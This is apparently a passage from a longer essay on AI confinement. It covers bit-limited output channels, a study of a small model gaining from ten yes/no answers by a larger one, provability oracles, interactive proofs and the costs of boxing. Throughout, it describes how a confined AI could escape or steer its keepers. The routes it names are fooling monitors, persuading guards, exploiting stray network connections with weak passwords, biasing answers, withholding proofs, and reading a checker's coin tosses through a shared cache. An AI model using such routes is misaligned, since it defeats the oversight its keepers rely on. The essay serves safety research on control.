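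This is a strong objection to barriers that work only while the AI is not too clever. A software sandbox fails once the AI finds a bug, a monitor once the AI can fool it, and a guard once the AI persuades him. Stacking many such barriers may help with today's models, but they may all fail at once with a later one.

Other barriers rest on premises that hold however capable the AI is. A device that passes ten bits lets out one of at most 1,024 messages. A more capable AI may choose a more harmful message, but the 2^n bound already counts the worst one. Metal and distance weaken a radio signal by the same factor no matter how clever the sender is. A valid proof about an output gate also stays valid, although a more capable AI may be better at finding where the real chip differs from the one in the proof.

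These premises can still be false from the start. A system can't send data through a cable that doesn't exist, however intelligent it is, but in Anthropic's tests there was a connection. Its models used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, to break into the real companies, so they didn't need to be exceptionally capable to exploit it.

For barriers of this kind, past experience is more useful. Technicians who leave a stray connection in one installation out of 100 won't become more careless because the model is smarter, and a second team can check the wiring before each run. The error rate could still change if the model helps design or configure its own enclosure. Keepers who want to rely on that rate have to leave the work to people or to a system they have better reason to trust.

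## What useful work can pass through so narrow an interface?

If nothing could leak out of an enclosure, the AI inside would be safe, but there would be no point in running it. Even if the keepers only watch the AI in a simulated world, they open a channel, because what they see can change what they do next. An AI that knows something about people could behave in ways that make its keepers want to release it. The keepers could try to hide all information about people from it, but they designed the simulated world, and its design reveals something about them.

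A useful AI has some influence on the world, so its keepers have to decide how much to allow for the work they want done. Some valuable work needs very few bits.

### Sorting tasks by bits

An AI needs log₂(N) bits to pick out one of N possible answers. The table applies this to some typical tasks. It counts a page of text as 24,000 bits and a token as 17 bits, which is about the most a token can carry with a vocabulary of 100,000.

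| Task | Example | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a claim | Does this theorem have a proof? | 1 |
| Choosing from a list that people wrote | Which of these 32 drug candidates should we test? | 5 |
| Forecasting | How likely is this bill to pass, to the nearest percent? | 7 |
| Ranking a list | Put the 32 drug candidates in order | 118 |
| Designing | A protein made of 300 amino acids | 1,300 |
| Writing out a proof | Ten pages | 240,000 |
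| Working continuously as an agent | A million tokens a day | 17 million a day |

If a random answer carries a one-in-a-million risk, the 2^n bound gives useful protection in the first three rows and none in the others.

An answer's length in bits is a poor guide to its value. A laboratory that can afford only one drug trial might save years by picking the right candidate out of 32, which takes 5 bits. A rough model suggests that the first few bits are the most valuable as well as the safest. Suppose the options on a list vary in quality along a bell curve, and the AI always names the best one. On average, the better of two options is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 32 is 2.1 above, the best of 1,024 is 3.2 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above. Going from 5 bits to 10 improves the gain over a random pick by a little more than half, but it raises the 2^n bound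 32-fold.

Having the AI choose from a list works only if the list contains a good option. If someone in the 10th century had listed 32 ways to cool a house, a 5-bit answer could have picked one of them but could not have added an air conditioner.

The keepers also need some reason to believe the answer. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this problem with chess. A player receives advice from an AI that may be trying to help the player win or may secretly be trying to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each, and a hostile AI is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. A typical chess position allows about 30 moves, so naming one takes about five bits. The player can still benefit from this advice, because recognizing a strong move is often easier than finding it.

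A bare yes or no that the player can't check is much less useful. If the AI is equally likely to be helpful or hostile, and a hostile one always gives the wrong answer, the answer carries no information. The chess paper describes the oracle approach as only moderately promising and expected to work for a short time at best. It still recommends more research because the stakes are high.

### Ten yes/no questions

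The one asking for advice can also be a weaker AI. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested how much a small model can gain from ten yes/no answers by a large one. They used two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The procedure resembles the game Twenty Questions:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether it applied a tax to the right items.
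3. Opus answers each question with yes or no.
4. Haiku revises its solution.

Opus's full answers averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the benchmark, so ten bits are only 0.06% to 0.37% of their uncompressed size.

The main results cover problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. After the ten answers, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. Rinberg and colleagues call this percentage the share of the capability gap that the small model recovers.

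But Haiku also got a second attempt and more time to think. To measure how much that helped, the team ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Haiku answers itself | Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| MATH, algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
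| MATH, number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came without help from Opus. Its answers added about two percentage points on average across the eight benchmarks. With them, Haiku solved about five more problems out of 110 on GSM8K and about three more out of 206 on Humanity's Last Exam. On AIME, Haiku did better when it answered its own questions than when Opus answered them. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems.

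Luck probably played a part too. When Haiku simply retried 39 AIME problems it had solved before, it got 59% of them wrong. It may have been able to solve some of the problems it failed if it had tried again.

It is also unclear whether Opus had the correct answers while it responded to the questions. According to the paper's main text it did, which would make the results too optimistic, since no real system could count on having them. But according to an appendix, Opus worked from its own solution in these runs. Two further comparisons, on a wider set of problems that included some Opus had failed, are clearer on this point. With the correct answers available, average recovery was 26.6%, compared with 23.9% for the control. Without them, in a version where a judge could end the exchange early, asking Opus gave almost no advantage, with average recovery of 22.0% compared with 21.9% for the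 control.

### Ten bits could have done more

Asking 100 questions instead of 10 brought small and inconsistent gains. On GSM8K, recovery rose from 23.3% to 27.6%, but on Humanity's Last Exam it fell from 7.9% to 7.6%.

The main problem seems to have been the questions Haiku asked. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten yes-or-no questions are always enough to find it, starting with "Is the answer 500 or more?" and halving the range each time. Opus had solved all 34 AIME problems in the table, and ten bits would have been enough to convey each answer. Haiku asked about its own reasoning instead, and recovered 7%.

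This sometimes worked. In 37% of the successful cases, Opus confirmed most of Haiku's work and exposed one or two mistakes, such as a misreading of "10 times more than". In another 31%, Opus answered yes to everything, and Haiku still found its own error. In the failures, Haiku often checked every step of a solution that had started out wrong. On programming tasks, it asked whether it should add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects) but never about the bug.

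Halving the possibilities with yes/no questions would also help a small model find the first five decimal places of √17, although Rinberg and colleagues suggest that no series of such questions would. There are 100,000 possible strings of five digits, so 17 questions are enough.

When Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, recovery rose to 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 51.5% on MBPP. The team ran this version to imitate a future small model that asks better questions. It would not suit a confined Opus, because the questions would also have to leave the enclosure as ordinary text, which Opus can word as it likes.

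All of these tests used problems whose answers a program or an answer key can check. Nobody has shown that the method works for advice, summaries or creative writing. If the large model is wrong, its answers can mislead the small one. The method also helps attackers, because it lets them get more valuable information out per bit.

### Tighter caps for stronger models

Rinberg and colleagues propose using this kind of exchange to set stricter egress limits for more capable models. The strongest model would answer only yes/no questions. A less capable "gateway" model would ask them and write the text that customers read.

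The bandwidth cap doesn't have to apply to the questions. A copy of the gateway model can run next to the strong model and produce the same questions there. If the copy and the original don't behave identically, a data diode can carry the questions inward at full speed while the cap still applies to the answers.

This would protect the weights extremely well. Suppose customers ask a million questions a day and each takes ten bits to answer. The strong model then sends out 1.25 megabytes a day, and stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 2,000 years.

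The narrow interface does much less to limit influence. The strong model can't choose the words that customers read, which makes persuasion harder, but it can still bias the gateway's answers. If random answers carried a risk of one in a million, the 2^n bound would give no protection after the second customer's question.

The proposal also assumes that more capable models are more dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the layers might add nothing if every model above a certain size is extremely dangerous.

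### A proof that never leaves the box

An untrusted AI's answer is more useful if a simple program can check it. In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky arrives at such a design by having Alice add restrictions as Bob raises objections. She starts with an AI sealed in a chamber on the Moon, answering questions over a single radio link. Bob objects that currents in its chips also produce radio waves. Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulated computers and tells it nothing about the real hardware or about people. Bob objects that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. After several more restrictions, Alice settles on the verifier that releases a single bit before thermite destroys it. People write the theorem in a formal language, and the AI looks for a proof based on Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms that supports nearly all ordinary mathematics.

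The proof may be thousands of pages long, and the AI can put any trick in it, but the verifier runs inside the box and nobody outside reads the proof.

A commenter on the dialogue compared the box to a good SAT solver. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of finding out whether any setting of many switches meets every condition on a list. Scheduling exams and checking circuits can both take this form. The commenter added that a box that always tries its best can also reveal the solution itself, one bit at a time. The keepers ask whether there is a solution with the first switch on, then ask about the second switch, and so on.

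An AI with goals of its own could exploit this. If some solutions have the first switch on and others have it off, the AI can either prove that a solution with the switch on exists or withhold the proof, and so steer the keepers toward the solution it prefers. To prevent this, the keepers need a way to verify "no" answers as well.

### Conversations with a checker

"No" answers are harder to prove than "yes" answers. The AI can show that a puzzle has a solution by presenting one, but a written proof that none exists might be far too long for anyone to check.

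Interactive proofs often get around this by letting the checker ask unpredictable questions. Suppose a woman claims that two brands of cola taste different, and a friend who can't taste the difference wants proof. The friend secretly tosses a coin to choose which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If the colas taste the same, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be almost certain that the colas taste different, even though he can't taste the difference himself.

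Around 1990, computer scientists proved that exchanges of this kind can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take extremely long. Such problems include showing that many puzzles have no solution and determining who wins many board games with perfect play.

In a confinement system, the AI takes the woman's part and a program inside the box takes the friend's. Their conversation stays in the box, and only the program's one-bit verdict leaves. Unless the AI refuses to cooperate, the question determines that bit in advance, apart from a tiny chance of error. The program's coin tosses must stay secret until the AI has committed itself. If the AI can read them early, for example through a cache it shares with the program, it can pass every test.

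Keepers can use such a system to get a long design without letting the AI choose it. They write a specification and ask for the shortest design that meets it, with ties broken alphabetically, so only one design qualifies. They then ask for it one bit at a time, and the program checks both "yes" and "no" answers. A 1,300-bit design takes about 1,300 questions once its length is known. The AI can still choose when to stop cooperating. If the keepers give up at the first refusal, there are 1,301 possible outcomes, so the AI has only about ten bits of choice.

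The design may still be dangerous if the specification is poor, though the AI can't have picked it for being dangerous. People can write precise specifications for circuits and some software, but "cures the disease without serious side effects" is not a mathematical statement.

Many useful tasks also depend on outside information. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that earlier methods for checking a single untrusted AI don't work when the calculation has to consult human judgment or the web. It presents methods for two special cases, one where the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the consulted answers are wrong, and one where the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple type of formula. The paper also aims to keep the work manageable for both the AI and the checker, since an interactive proof is of little use if it is much harder to carry out than solving the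 original problem.

### Would one bit have been enough?

Bob accepts that Alice's final design might be safe but asks what anyone would do with it. Alice suggests asking the AI whether the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem about prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He wants something decisive, such as protection against other people's dangerous AI, and doesn't think a little more mathematics qualifies.

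His evidence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works on AI safety. Researchers there rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is coming up with the right theorems. Bob estimates that if they had always had Alice's box, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would be only a week or a month ahead. Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too. Bob replies that this would again give the AI a rich output channel and a chance to influence how people design future AI.

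A result from October 2026 lets us test this objection. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of the switch puzzle in which each condition involves at most three switches. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings. Methods faster than trying them all have existed for decades, but their running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method needs at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some fixed number c greater than 1.

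OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^(O(n/√log n))

steps, where O(...) means "at most a constant times". This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough puzzles the algorithms beat c^n for every c greater than 1.

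Alice's box could have delivered this result as a single bit. The hypothesis had been public for 27 years, so the box's keepers could have written down the theorem in advance. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI released a machine-checkable version of its proof in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper does, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. A verifier inside a box could have checked that proof and released a 1 to indicate that it was valid.

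Researchers would have known from that 1 alone that there was a faster algorithm to find. They would also have known to rethink the results that used the hypothesis to show that other problems have no fast solution. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) puts the number that need rethinking at hundreds if not thousands.

The box's keepers would not have known how badly the hypothesis had failed. Brunner and colleagues rescue many of the old results, in a weaker form, by replacing it with an older and more cautious assumption. That assumption rules out only algorithms much faster than the published ones, such as one that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps. To learn how badly the hypothesis had failed, the keepers would have had to ask about particular running times. With a few more bits, they could have learned that an algorithm as fast as the published ones exists. If they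 had asked whether a much faster one exists, a 0 would have meant only that the AI hadn't produced a proof, because no proof rules out such an algorithm.

Some further discoveries also need very little information. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, considers idealized computers that always guess correctly which step to take next. The running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms is enough to show that ordinary computers can simulate these machines in less than exponential time. For a faster simulation, Strassle had to use a stronger result from inside the proofs.

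The keepers need the full text to get the algorithm itself, or to learn anything they didn't think to ask about. For example, OpenAI's algorithm also counts how many solutions a puzzle has, which an answer of 1 to the question about the hypothesis wouldn't have revealed. This supports Bob's point that choosing the right question is a large part of the work.

The full text is not yet of much practical use either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates how large a problem must be before algorithms of this type beat the best older ones. For general 3-SAT, it finds no gain below about 2^6000 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For now, the text is useful mainly for ideas that people can study and improve. Even those ideas are hard to extract, and Impagliazzo said he would have preferred a human discoverer who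 could explain the thinking behind the proof.

In this case, one bit would have conveyed much of the immediate news, and a few more would have conveyed some of its consequences, but researchers would have had much less to build on than they got from the full paper. Neither the bit nor the paper would be decisive by Bob's standard, since the refutation doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. But most useful work fails that standard, whether or not a confined AI produced it.

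### Costs outside the box

Confinement also slows the people who build and use the AI. Training one model at several sites is especially hard under the SL5 draft, which forbids any direct network connection between Weight Enclaves. Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, sending a complete update for a trillion 16-bit weights would take more than five years. Ordinary training may need thousands of updates a day, so exchanging them once a day on hand-carried drives would require a very different method.

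The limits on output may be less of a burden. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of the most capable models to come increasingly from research inside the company, and less from sales to customers. Such a company could keep most of the model's output within the secure network, though its researchers would still have to wait for tests and approval before running new code in an enclave. Such delays hurt a company in a race, and the group behind the draft says it has tried to take competitive pressure into account. It plans for companies to prepare early so that they can switch to the full standard within six months of deciding to.

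A company can't remove the danger posed by other companies' AIs by confining its own. Suppose ten companies each run an AI that has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 65%. If one company confines its AI perfectly, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten companies reduce their risk to 1% each, it falls to just under 10%.

Bob uses a version of this argument against oracles in general. An AI that can act in the world might be able to stop other dangerous AIs, whereas one that only answers questions probably can't. He concludes that an oracle is worth building only if it is much safer or much easier to build than an AI that acts. This is a strong reason not to treat confinement as a complete plan, but a weaker reason to leave an untrusted AI unconfined, because an AI powerful enough to stop all the others would be especially dangerous if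 it had the wrong goals.

A developer that had the only such AI for, say, six months could still use that lead to ask it which safety experiments to run first, or to have it prove that important software is secure. The benefit would depend on whether short or machine-checked answers can achieve enough before rivals catch up.

That lead may be very short. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. If either company had kept its proof confined and released only a single bit, 1, everyone could still have read the other company's algorithm.
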